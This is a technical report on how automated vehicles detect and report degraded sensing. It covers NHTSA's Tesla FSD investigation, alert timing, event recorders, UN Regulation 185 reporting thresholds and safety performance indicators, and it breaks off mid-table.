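| Claim | Source | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, the system missed the conditions or alerted the driver only just before impact | NHTSA | A preliminary finding from incident data |
| The update may have affected three of nine crashes | Tesla | The manufacturer's own analysis after the event |
| Tesla may have under-reported crashes | NHTSA | An inference from gaps that Tesla described in its data and labelling |
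| FSD has a safety defect | The subject of NHTSA's investigation | An allegation, not yet decided |

### What NHTSA asked for in July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concentrates on conditions that a vehicle cannot clear for itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may fall outside that definition, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. Several of the requests would supply the missing terms of the time budget:

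| Part of the budget | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Detection | The time from when fog or another obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, and a list of conditions it cannot recognise |
| Decision | The time from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or hand over |
| Alert | The time from first detection to the alert, and the confidence value that triggers it |
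| Response | The time between the alert and disengagement, any braking or steering by the car, and studies of drivers' reaction times |
| Outcome | For each crash, the time between the last visibility alert and the impact, and the car's speed |

NHTSA also requested the greatest distance at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Engineers could then repeat the calculation for the lorry using the car's real detection distances.

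NHTSA wants counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for two versions of the detection software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. These counts give the rate of false alarms. They also give the rate of missed detections, which can't be calculated from the crashes.

NHTSA needs the time intervals as well as the counts, because even a detection half a second before impact could be counted as a true positive. It also asked how many training and test examples contain fog, glare or airborne dust, since a good overall score might come mainly from easier scenes.

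In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asks Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they must intervene.

One possible reason for such a change is that the alert often appeared when the driver had nothing to do, so a red light and a chime exaggerated the danger and annoyed people. But a silent alert works only when the driver looks at it. Suppose the driver in the fog glances at the screen every six seconds and needs two seconds to respond after noticing the alert. With 2.5 seconds left in the budget, the driver has to notice it within half a second, which is likely with a chime but has only about an 8% chance of happening without one.

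NHTSA also listed 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It asked whether each implies more capability than the system has. A driver who has read that the car can handle a whiteout has less reason to intervene when warned in fog.

### Tesla's position and the August deadline

According to NHTSA, Tesla has said in its manuals and earlier communications with the agency that FSD requires an attentive driver at all times. This implies that drivers should watch the road and not depend on an alert. That position is consistent with how Level 2 systems work and with UN Regulation No 171. The alert still matters, because the regulation also requires the system to give drivers enough information to supervise it, and drivers cannot tell what the cameras can no longer see.

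Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which Musk defended the removal of radar, arguing that ordinary radar had become a source of noise and that cameras alone would be safer. He conceded that high-resolution radar combined with cameras would be better but said that no such radar existed, which Electrek's editor disputes.

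Musk's argument is about which sensors the car should use to drive, which is a separate question from how it should detect that its cameras have failed. A radar too noisy to steer by might still reveal a vehicle that the cameras had missed. A car with only cameras has to detect the loss of visibility from the impaired images. However, a noisy radar used as a monitor would also raise false alarms about bridges and parked cars.

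NHTSA has asked for the background to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. Electrek infers from the title alone that Tesla knew radar would help in these conditions, but acknowledges that it does not know what the document contains.

In April 2025 Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the camera degradation caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have it. The claim concerns only glare, so even if it is correct, it doesn't establish that the cameras can see through fog or dust.

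Tesla's broader defence is its crash record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures combine all conditions, so a car could do better than a human driver in clear weather, where most driving takes place, and still do worse in fog. FSD's record would also look better if drivers switched it off in poor visibility, because the hardest miles would count as manual driving. NHTSA has requested mileage by month, driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so those totals cannot be used to calculate a crash rate in fog.

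Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to submit all 24 answers, and could face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond. On 5 August, Tesla asked for more time. The next day, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight answers to 23 September. These include the "Radar Saves Us" material, the details of each crash, the list of alerts with their thresholds, and the changes made to reduce false detections. The answers about time intervals, the loss of the chime and the two programs' error counts were still due on 12 August.

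The extension doesn't show whether Tesla met either deadline. Digital Trends' October 2026 timeline lists no recall or closure in this investigation, but it also omits the July request, so it is weak evidence that nothing else has happened.

The public may never see the most useful answers. In the summer of 2025, Tesla asked for its entire response to follow-up questions to be kept confidential, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists. In March 2026, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) asked for the same protection for marked data on eight incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* counted 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the investigation and found that nearly all were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests. Outside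 engineers need error counts and alert times to judge the warnings. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their software, but these figures reveal little about how it works.

### How false warnings slow the response

Drivers learn from experience what an alert means. If the first 20 visibility alerts appear on clear roads, a driver would sensibly look up and check before braking at the next one. In the fog example, a one-second check leaves the driver 1.5 of the original 2.5 seconds. If the lorry is still 150 metres away, too far to see, the driver may conclude that this alert is false too.

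Some unwanted alerts are accurate. A warning that fog has reduced the cameras' range may be correct but tell the driver nothing new. An alert may also come when the car has already slowed down enough and the driver has nothing to do. Engineers who count only false alarms will miss both kinds, although drivers learn from each to ignore the next alert. With insulin devices, too many alerts at night can lead patients to stop using the automation.

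A control room supervisor has more alerts to handle as the number of vehicles grows. Suppose a supervisor watches ten shuttles, each of which sends six alerts an hour, and needs 40 seconds to deal with each alert. The alerts take up 40 minutes of every hour, even if nothing serious happens. If four of the six come from rain that affects all the shuttles alike, the software can combine those 40 alerts into four, which leaves the supervisor with 24 alerts an hour and 16 minutes of work. The software should still list every shuttle affected, because one of them may also have mud on its lens.

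### Fewer alerts or earlier ones

An earlier warning usually requires a more sensitive monitor, which gives more false alarms. A stricter monitor protects the driver's trust but uses up the time budget. These hypothetical figures show why neither extreme need be best:

| Monitor setting | Fog episodes with an alert early enough | Drivers who then respond in time | Episodes in which both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
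| Sensitive | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Medium | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| Strict | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Which monitor is best depends on how sharply drivers' rate of responding in time falls as false alarms increase. If 75% of drivers still responded in time to the sensitive monitor, the last figure in its row would be 71%, the best of the three. A manufacturer has to measure how drivers respond after weeks of using the system, because the monitor's error counts don't include this and an hour's trial is too short for people to learn to ignore the alerts.

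The settings for braking have a similar problem. NHTSA asked Tesla about every update since April 2023 that aimed to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unnecessary braking they cause. It also asked whether those updates increased missed detections. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous because the car behind may not stop in time. A manufacturer that makes its monitor less sensitive may reduce that danger but miss more cases of poor visibility.

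The conflict is less severe if the car slows gently as soon as the monitor detects possible fog and sounds the chime only when the driver must act. Suppose the car in the fog starts to slow at 1 m/s² after one second, when the monitor triggers the alert. The driver can then wait until 5.4 seconds after entering the fog to brake harder, so the time left to respond rises from 2.5 to 4.2 seconds. With the response times assumed earlier, about 94% of drivers would act in time, up from about 68%. If there turns out to be no fog, the car will have slowed by a few kilometres per hour without sounding the chime.

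This seems a better compromise than choosing between early and late alerts, but frequent slowing would annoy passengers and the drivers behind, and some users would override it with the accelerator. Slowing also depends on the same detection as the alert. If the monitor misses the fog completely, as it may have done in some of the Tesla crashes, the car will neither slow down nor warn anyone.

### Showing uncertainty all the time

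The system could also continuously show the driver how well it can see. A display might give the current detection range, which would shrink from 150 metres to 50 as the fog thickened. UN Regulation No 171 defines detection range as the distance at which a system can reliably recognise an object, allowing for wear. The system would have to estimate that distance in current conditions, perhaps from the farthest lane markings its cameras can detect.

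A continuous display of the system's capability would let the driver notice a gradual decline before it reached an alert threshold. It would also avoid alarms that flicker on and off around a threshold or that the driver dismisses as false. But looking at a display takes the driver's attention off the road, which is itself a risk in fog. The display could support an audible alert but would be a poor substitute for one.

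A wrong reading on the display might also do more harm than a missing alert. If the monitor failed to detect the effect of glare, the screen would still show 150 metres and might reassure a driver who was about to take over. The makers would need to calibrate the estimate against measured distances in glare, fog and dust, as they would calibrate a network's confidence.

To find out whether such a display helps, researchers could compare drivers who have it with drivers who receive only alerts, and include trips on which the display is wrong. They should record eye movements as well as braking. If both groups brake equally early, the drivers with the display may never have looked at it, or the fog may have been so obvious that nobody needed it. Eye movements would help distinguish these explanations, which require different design changes.

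## Recording degraded episodes and reporting them to authorities

In many of its requests to Tesla, NHTSA asked when events happened, such as when fog first came into view and when the driver received an alert. A manufacturer can answer such requests only if its vehicles saved those times, including on trips that ended without a crash. Each degraded episode, which runs from the start of a problem until the system has recovered, needs its own record.

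### The record of one episode

The shuttle's posture message describes the present, and each new message replaces the last. The record keeps the history. For the muddy camera, it might contain these entries:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Onset | 15:39:00, estimated afterwards from stored images |
| First detection | 15:42:00, by the blockage detector |
| Posture changes | 15:42:01, blocked camera added; the overall state was already "degraded" because of the rain |
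| Gate decisions | 15:42:01, speed limit lowered to 29 km/h; permission to continue expires at the next stop |
| Alerts | Sent at 15:42:01, displayed in the control room at 15:42:02 |
| Human response | 15:42:20, supervisor opens the camera image; 15:43:10, supervisor orders the shuttle to wait at the next stop |
| End state | 15:45:00, parked at a bus stop with the doors open |
| Recovery | 16:10, technician cleans the lens; 16:11, detector has found no blockage for one minute; 16:12, supervisor permits the next trip |
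| Software version | 4.7.1, with the thresholds then in force |
| Raw data | Images, lidar returns and monitor outputs from before the onset until the stop |

The posture message gave 15:42 as the time of onset because the detector first detected the mud then. An engineer who reviews the stored images may find that the mud had already been there for three minutes. The record therefore needs separate fields for onset and detection, and engineers must be able to correct the onset time later.

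The record of gate decisions should include permissions as well as restrictions. If the shuttle hits something on its way to the stop, investigators will want to know which rule let it continue and what information the rule was based on. The rain needs its own record because it began at 15:10 and may continue long after the technician cleans the lens.

The shuttle and the control room also have separate clocks. If the control room's clock is two seconds slow, the alert will seem to have arrived before the shuttle sent it. The two computers can synchronise their clocks regularly and save the remaining difference with each record.

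### Late detection or late warning

Suppose that on another day the blockage detector works quickly, but a congested radio link holds up the alert. The supervisor learns of the mud at the same time in both cases:

| Event | Slow detector | Slow radio link |
|---|---|---|
| Mud lands on the lens | 15:39:00 | 15:39:00 |
| Detector notices it | 15:42:00 | 15:39:05 |
| Speed gate lowers the limit | 15:42:01 | 15:39:06 |
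| Control room displays the alert | 15:42:02 | 15:42:02 |
| Supervisor opens the image | 15:42:20 | 15:42:20 |
| **Detection delay** | 180 s | 5 s |
| **Warning delay** | 2 s | 177 s |
| **Response time** | 18 s | 18 s |

A log that began with the alert would be the same whether the detector or the radio link was slow. If the detector was slow, the shuttle drove about 1.5 km at 30 km/h with no restriction, and the makers need a better detector. If the link was slow, the shuttle had a lower speed limit within six seconds, and the makers need to give alerts priority over other radio traffic.

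### What makes a recorder save data

Saving everything takes a lot of storage. If the shuttle's four cameras together produce 20 MB of compressed images per second, an hour of driving takes up 72 GB. Vehicles therefore usually overwrite old data continuously and keep a short stretch only when a trigger occurs, so the choice of trigger limits what anyone can learn later.

Ordinary cars already have event data recorders, which store values such as speed around the time of a crash. A definition on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, describes the trigger as a crash or other physical occurrence that exceeds a threshold, or the firing of a restraint such as an airbag. The definition excludes audio and video from the event data.

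Automated vehicles are to have a second device, the data storage system for automated driving. TRL, a British transport research company, compares it to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. The device logs time-stamped flags, for example when the vehicle begins a fallback, so that investigators can check whether the system followed the correct procedure. TRL says the challenge is to define a dataset that investigators can also use to explain near misses and emergency manoeuvres.

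Doherty (2021) quotes a UN framework document under which recorders would collect data on "malfunctions, degradations or failures". The stated purpose was to establish the cause of a crash and the status of the system and driver. A recorder built only for that purpose would not need to keep data from a trip that ends safely after the system degrades.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the amendments prepared for the UN's June 2026 vote made visual images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. This is probably enough for a sudden event. In the earlier example of the car in fog, however, the driver brakes only when the lorry comes into view, and the crash happens about 8.2 seconds after the car enters the fog. If the impact is the trigger, the images begin about 1.2 seconds after the car enters the fog, too late to show when the fog first became visible. If hard braking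 is the trigger, they begin just as the car enters the fog.

Slow changes are harder to capture. If the blockage detector triggers the shuttle's recorder at 15:42:00, the images begin at 15:41:53, almost three minutes after the mud landed. The recorder could also keep one image from each camera every ten seconds for a day. At half a megabyte per image, this would take only about 17 GB, and it would date the onset to within ten seconds.

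### Why silent degradation leaves no recording

Suppose mud on a shuttle's sensor hides a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, sees the shuttle coming and steps back. If no monitor detects a fault, a recorder triggered only by impacts or detected faults will save nothing, although this is the kind of event that makers most need to study.

Systems can catch near misses by recording when time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction, triggers it. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a November 2025 European Commission proposal for such a trigger and a position paper on the idea from the associations of car makers and parts suppliers. GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders and Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* lists further proposals from January 2026, including one on how long to record when automatic emergency braking triggers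 the recording.

At 30 km/h, a shuttle is 1.8 seconds from a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, so a trigger set to a time to collision of 2 seconds would save the data. But the shuttle can calculate the time to collision only for objects it has detected. If it first detects the pedestrian at 5 metres, or 0.6 seconds, the trigger fires late, but the stored seconds beforehand still show what the cameras missed. If it never detects the pedestrian, the trigger doesn't fire.

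The Commission has some evidence that such measures are useful. It tested them on SHRP2, a large collection of human driving data that includes 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, time to collision scored 0.832 at telling crashes from normal driving, and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, meaning that they rank a crash as more dangerous than a stretch of normal driving about 83% and 88% of the time, respectively. The measures are therefore accurate enough for choosing which data to keep, but the test does not show how well a vehicle with a muddy lens would measure those distances.

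Some triggers do not depend on the vehicle's perception. A passenger can press a button, a remote operator can intervene, or a technician can find dirt on a lens that the vehicle reported as clean. The recorder can also save short clips at random for people to check. If 100 shuttles each save 20 clips a day, and 1 clip in 1,000 contains a missed pedestrian, the makers will find about two misses a day that no alarm would have revealed.

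The record should also include human commands. A British paper of October 2026 lists among the flaws in the UN text that it omits the recording of remote termination, a command that disables automated driving until someone withdraws it. Without an entry for the command, a vehicle that a person stopped could look like one that stopped because of a fault.

### The UN rules of June 2026

WP.29, the UN forum for vehicle rules, adopted two texts on automated driving on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

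Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest because of the objection period in the United Nations notice to governments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* predicted that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which is too early for this regulation.

The global regulation takes effect only through national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country that signed the underlying agreement is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of the regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot. The law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its regulations, though manufacturers may follow it to sell the same vehicle in several markets (*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*,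 2026).

Both texts make reports from the road unusually important. In minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring. The safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. An authority that approves a shuttle on the basis of a safety case needs to know when the shuttle's performance in service contradicts it.

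Under the draft that Sidley summarised, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in operation, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to update their list of hazards. The recorder must protect its data against manipulation and make it available in a standard format through an electronic interface. Manufacturers must also explain how to interpret the data. An investigator can learn little from a flag such as "perception degraded" without knowing what triggered it.

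Reportable occurrences include failing to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. SAE argued in April that the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition in an unsafe place. In July 2026, the group working on the guidance removed the passages about the chosen stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The revised example is a vehicle that does not reach a safe state in the way its manufacturer's safety case describes. The group postponed the case of a vehicle that stops and is then involved in a collision before it moves again.

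If a manufacturer's safety case allows stops in live traffic lanes, the authority may learn only about the stops that lead to a reportable crash.

### Which degradations are worth reporting

The hardest category to define is a performance issue that constitutes an unreasonable risk to safety. A July 2026 proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would describe it as a deviation, degradation or performance limitation that affects a system's ability to drive within its declared ODD. The events behind it would have to present an unreasonable risk "and/or" exceed expected variability or acceptable degradation.

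Either condition would be enough on a literal reading. But the category's name refers only to unreasonable risk, so a manufacturer could argue that an unexpected degradation that poses only a small risk doesn't belong in it. The same proposal would delete references to an identified reduction in safety margins and to exceeding overall thresholds for exposure to hazards. It would also change "suggests" to "could suggest".

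The deleted reference to safety margins would have been the clearest reason to report the muddy shuttle, because its margin shrank when its reliable range fell from 30 metres to 15, even though it hit nobody. The argument for deleting the reference is that margins shrink all the time. Every shower shortens a camera's range somewhat, and an authority doesn't need a separate report each time it rains.

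"Expected variability" deals with this problem but lets the manufacturer largely decide what counts as expected. For example, two makers of the same shuttle might declare different normal variation in its reliable range, one 25 to 35 metres and the other 12 to 35. If mud cuts the range to 15 metres, only the first maker has something to report. The maker that expected worse performance therefore reports less, unless the authority checked the declared range before approving the vehicle.

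The definition does not fit the shuttle's operation in moderate rain well. Nobody has measured how the shuttle performs in those conditions, so there is no expected performance to deviate from. A rule that covers only deviations would not cover degradation caused by a lack of evidence.

An overall measure of risk can also hide a dangerous state. Under a 2022 EU regulation, risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Suppose shuttles drive with muddy cameras for 1% of their distance, at ten times a human driver's risk, and otherwise at half of it. Their overall risk is

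0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 0.6

times the human level. The fleet passes, although the muddy state is ten times as dangerous as a human driver. An authority can avoid this by comparing each degradation mode separately with a human driver in the same conditions.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, a May draft of the guidance offers explanations, reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences "without introducing new obligations". GlobalAutoRegs also notes that in April the European Commission had proposed removing the word "expected" from one explanation of reportable occurrences to avoid implying an obligation. Another proposal on the site would state that manufacturers analyse every occurrence but that an analysis need not lead to a correction. This is sensible, since a thorough investigation may find that the vehicle behaved well.

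By October the two main critics, the Commission and Britain, wanted more precision. The Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, longer reporting templates and "leading" indicators such as near misses. Britain listed drafting problems, including undefined units, missing rows in the templates, two conflicting ways of describing the damaged area of a vehicle, and a definition of "critical occurrence" that it considers logically inconsistent. Two manufacturers could fill in templates with these flaws honestly and still produce figures that aren't comparable.

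These fixes will take time. A successor group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda includes in-service monitoring and reporting, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group has until January 2029 to draft amendments. The guidance could be adopted in March 2027, about two months after Regulation No. 185 may take effect, so the first manufacturers to apply for approval may have to interpret the thresholds themselves.

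### Duties in the EU, the United States and China

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), whose current version dates from 24 March 2026, covers fully automated vehicles in a predefined area or on a predefined route, which would include the shuttle. It defines in-service reporting as data that a manufacturer reports as evidence of safety performance in the field, and this definition does not mention crashes. Its definition of operational safety covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection or fog. Degradation without a crash therefore falls under in-service reporting, although these definitions set no threshold at which a single episode must be reported.

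In the US federal system, crashes trigger reporting. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 systems. If fog blocks a car's cameras and the driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, the order doesn't require a report. Even a crash can go unreported if the manufacturer's data don't reveal it, as NHTSA suspects may have happened at Tesla.

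NHTSA (2026) published a notice on 4 March asking to extend this collection of reports for three years. The changes it describes reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. After 14 public comments, NHTSA followed up with a request for a "reinstatement" instead of an extension, which suggests that the earlier approval had lapsed. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving, possibly with a chapter on capturing and reporting data. The public can comment until 31 July 2027.

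State authorities can fill part of the gap by asking companies for records. Waymo disclosed its 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. But that filing followed a highly visible failure, and regulators can't request records of episodes they don't know about.

China's GB 44721 specifies how a vehicle must stop, but the summary on GlobalAutoRegs includes no duty to report the stop. According to minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Chinese representative said the national rules build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions. This makes a reporting duty plausible but doesn't confirm it.

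| Rules | Starting point for a report | Degradation without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Safety-relevant occurrences, including failed fallbacks and unreasonable risks | Reportable in some cases; the threshold is in dispute |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Evidence of safety performance in service | Within the definition, which sets no threshold |
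| US Standing General Order | Certain crashes | Not reportable |
| China's GB 44721 | No reporting duty in the published summary | Not established |

### Aviation and medical devices

Aviation authorities receive reports of many events in which nothing was damaged. The list of reportable occurrences in EU law, on EUR-Lex, includes any rejected take-off, a precautionary landing, and the inability to achieve "required or expected performance" during take-off or landing. *AMC 20-8A Occurrence reporting*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), extends reporting to irregular circumstances that may have endangered an aircraft and allows 72 hours for the initial report.

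"Expected performance" works as a standard in aviation because pilots have figures for it. Before take-off, they calculate how much runway the aircraft should need from its weight, the temperature and the wind. If it needs much more, something is wrong, even if the runway is long enough. An automated vehicle could have similar figures if its maker had to declare a reliable detection range for each tested combination of light, rain and speed.

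European Commission (2012) concluded that, despite reporting rules, aviation authorities were not sufficiently aware of all safety occurrences. It attributed this to differences between countries over what had to be reported and to people's fear of reporting. The remedy for that fear is a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes they report.

The US Food and Drug Administration requires medical device manufacturers to report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A similar test would be useful for the muddy shuttle because it would replace an argument about variability with the more practical question of whether the shuttle would have stopped for a pedestrian.

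The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation counts a deterioration in a device's performance as an incident. Manufacturers must report serious incidents individually, along with any significant rise in the frequency or severity of certain less serious ones. This second kind of report, called a trend report, suits software that learns from data. For example, a program that looks for tumours may become less accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner. The program will not report a malfunction, and each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error, so someone has to compare many scans with later diagnoses to detect the decline.

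### How broad reporting should be

The best argument for reporting degraded episodes that don't end in a crash is that they can reveal faults sooner. Suppose a software fault makes shuttles stop late once in every 10,000 km and causes a crash once in every million km. A fleet that drives 100,000 km a week would have about ten late stops in the first week, but would take ten weeks on average to have a crash. Reports from several manufacturers could also reveal a weakness in a sensor they all buy from the same supplier, which each manufacturer might miss because it has seen only a few cases.

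The number of reports is a serious objection to reporting every degraded episode. If 1,000 shuttles each had six episodes a day, their operators would file about 2.2 million reports a year. At ten minutes per report, an authority would need more than 200 full-time staff to read them. Most reports would concern rain or dirty lenses, and the staff would soon pay less attention to them, as supervisors do with frequent false alarms.

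Authorities don't need a separate report of every episode. A manufacturer could immediately report any episode in which a fallback failed, a vehicle stopped in a dangerous place, or a person would probably have been hurt in slightly different circumstances. It could send the rest as monthly counts for each degradation mode, with the distance driven in that mode, and keep the full records in case the authority asks for them. The monthly figures could also include driving in untested conditions, even when nothing went wrong.

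Counts of degraded episodes are comparable only if all operators count in the same way. When a storm affects 200 shuttles, one operator might report one episode while another reports 200. If a sensor's status flickers five times in a minute, that could count as one episode or five. The rules have to specify when an episode begins and ends, and how long a recovery must last before the next problem counts as new.

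The incentive not to detect problems is harder to remove. Suppose mud blocks 1,000 lenses a year in each of two fleets. The first fleet's monitors detect 95% of the blockages, and the second fleet's detect 40%:

| | First fleet | Second fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked lenses | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reported episodes | 950 | 400 |
| Silent episodes | 50 | 600 |

An authority that compared only the reports would conclude that the fleet with fewer of them was safer. If it then restricted the other fleet, every manufacturer would have a reason to install a less sensitive monitor. Even an honest company under pressure to reduce its reports could make its monitor less sensitive, because raising a threshold is easier than keeping lenses clean.

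Authorities can check the counts against information that doesn't come from the monitors. If the second fleet's technicians cleaned mud off 1,000 lenses and its vehicles reported 400, the difference shows how many the monitors missed. Inspectors could also cover part of a lens on a few vehicles without warning and see whether the vehicles report it. Both checks would work better if authorities penalized companies much more for problems that inspectors discover than for problems the companies report themselves. A high count from a company that passes these checks would then be evidence of good monitoring.

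The reports also have to reach people who can use them. The Commission's October proposals include confidentiality rules for when authorities share data, and a formal process for using findings to make corrections and review the vehicle's approval. A town choosing between two shuttle operators would also benefit from seeing their monthly counts of blocked cameras and failed fallbacks.

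## Reporting performance outside the evaluated envelope

An authority or town that reads a monthly count of a shuttle's late stops needs to know which ones happened in conditions the makers had tested. If they tested the shuttle only in dry weather and light rain, a late stop in drizzle contradicts what they told the town. A late stop in a downpour adds one to the count in the same way, but the makers had promised nothing about heavy rain.

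### What each report does to the claim

Suppose the shuttle's safety case claims that shuttles of this type stop late for a pedestrian at most 5 times per million km in daylight, with clean sensors, in rain of up to 2.5 mm per hour and at up to 40 km/h. The conditions are the evaluated envelope, and the rate is the claimed performance. An operator may have to make one of three reports.

| Report | Example | Effect on the claim | Response |
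|---|---|---|---|
| Performance below the claim, inside the envelope | Ten late stops in a million km of dry daylight driving | The claim is probably false | Restrict every shuttle of the type, find the cause, and recheck decisions that relied on the claim |
| Operation outside the envelope | Rain of 4 mm per hour | The claim stands but doesn't cover this driving | Apply the limits for untested conditions, record the distance, and decide whether to test |
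| Unable to tell | The rain gauge has failed | Nobody knows whether the claim applies | Restrict the shuttle as if it were outside, repair the gauge, and establish the conditions later |

A late stop outside the evaluated envelope can still cast doubt on the performance claimed inside it. If worn brakes caused a late stop in a downpour, they could also have caused one on a dry day. The operator therefore has to look for the cause before filing the event under "untested conditions".

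When the gauge fails, the operator can often determine afterwards whether the vehicle was inside the envelope, for instance from the town's weather radar. Until it does, it should keep the distance driven and the events during the failure in a separate category. Otherwise it could count the uneventful kilometres as inside the envelope and the late stops as outside, which would improve the in-envelope record by both adding distance and removing late stops.

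### Safety performance indicators

ANSI/UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, requires safety performance indicators to detect when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that these indicators link the safety case to information from operation, so that makers can detect safety measures that looked sufficient during design but may not work.

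Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, found the standard's wording too loose because people were applying the term "safety performance indicator" to any useful measurement. They define an indicator as a metric, measured rather than derived from theory, that has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. A measurement without a threshold or a claim is only a key performance indicator. Their example is how smoothly a vehicle takes corners, which matters to passengers but may have little to do with crashes.

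They also explain why a number alone is not enough. If a camera misses 1% of pedestrians, whether that is acceptable depends on what the other sensors detect and where the vehicle drives. For the shuttle, the makers might set these indicators:

| Metric | Threshold | Claim it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Late stops inside the envelope | 5 per million km | The shuttle stops in time for pedestrians |
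| Pedestrians that the front left camera misses but the lidar detects | 2% | The cameras and lidar together miss very few pedestrians |
| Dirty lenses that technicians find but the detector did not report | 1 in 20 | The shuttle detects a blocked camera |

The last two measurements can reveal a problem before anyone is in danger. Koopman and Kane call such measurements leading metrics, and contrast them with lagging metrics such as collisions.

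Koopman and Kane treat a breach as falsifying the claim, while Carlson, in an industry talk, describes the claim as only "potentially invalid". This small difference matters when events are rare. Suppose the shuttles drive 200,000 km a month and their true rate is 2 late stops per million km, well within the claim. In about one month in 16, chance alone will produce two or more late stops, a rate of at least 10 per million km.

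Waiting for four late stops in a month would avoid most of these false breaches. But if the true rate had risen to 10 per million, twice the claimed limit, the chance of detecting the increase in any given month would be only 14%. The operator could instead start a review at the first breach and withdraw the claim when the evidence is stronger. The sequential tests described earlier suit this approach because they allow repeated checks without accumulating false alarms.

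Koopman and Kane point out that a single incident doesn't necessarily break a budget of one incident per 100 million km, because it may be the one the budget allowed for. How strong the evidence is depends on how far the fleet has driven. At exactly the budgeted rate, a fleet has a 63% chance of at least one incident in 100 million km, so one is unremarkable. The chance in the first 1 million km is only 1%, so an incident that early is already good evidence that the true rate is higher than budgeted.

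An indicator differs from an onboard monitor because no shuttle can calculate the fleet's rate of late stops from its own sensors, and a single vehicle may not be able to respond to the breach. The people who maintain the safety case have to act on it. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) propose that these people feed the measurements back into the risk assessment that underlies the safety case, using an aircraft that taxis by itself as an example.

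### How a fleet average hides the rain

Companies more often publish averages over all their driving. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call "safer than a human driver" a superficial measure and argue that deciding what is safe enough requires much more. A company can also easily improve an average without improving the vehicle. Gyagenda and Roth criticise California's disengagement rate, which measures how often automated driving ends and a person takes over. A company can lower this rate by choosing easier routes, times of day or weather.

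An average can mislead even when it is accurate. Suppose another operator's shuttles are also designed for heavy rain, but their makers have never tested them in it. The shuttles have driven 2 million km inside their evaluated envelope with four late stops, a rate of 2 per million km. They have also driven 15,000 km in heavy rain without a late stop.

Zero events don't imply a rate of zero. If late stops happen independently at a constant rate *λ* per kilometre, the probability of having none in *d* kilometres is e^(−*λd*). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty record would have only a 5% chance:

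e^(−*λd*) = 0.05, so *λ* ≈ 3/*d*

For 15,000 km, 3/*d* is 0.0002 per kilometre, or 200 per million km.

| Driving | Distance | Late stops | Observed rate per million km | 95% upper bound per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
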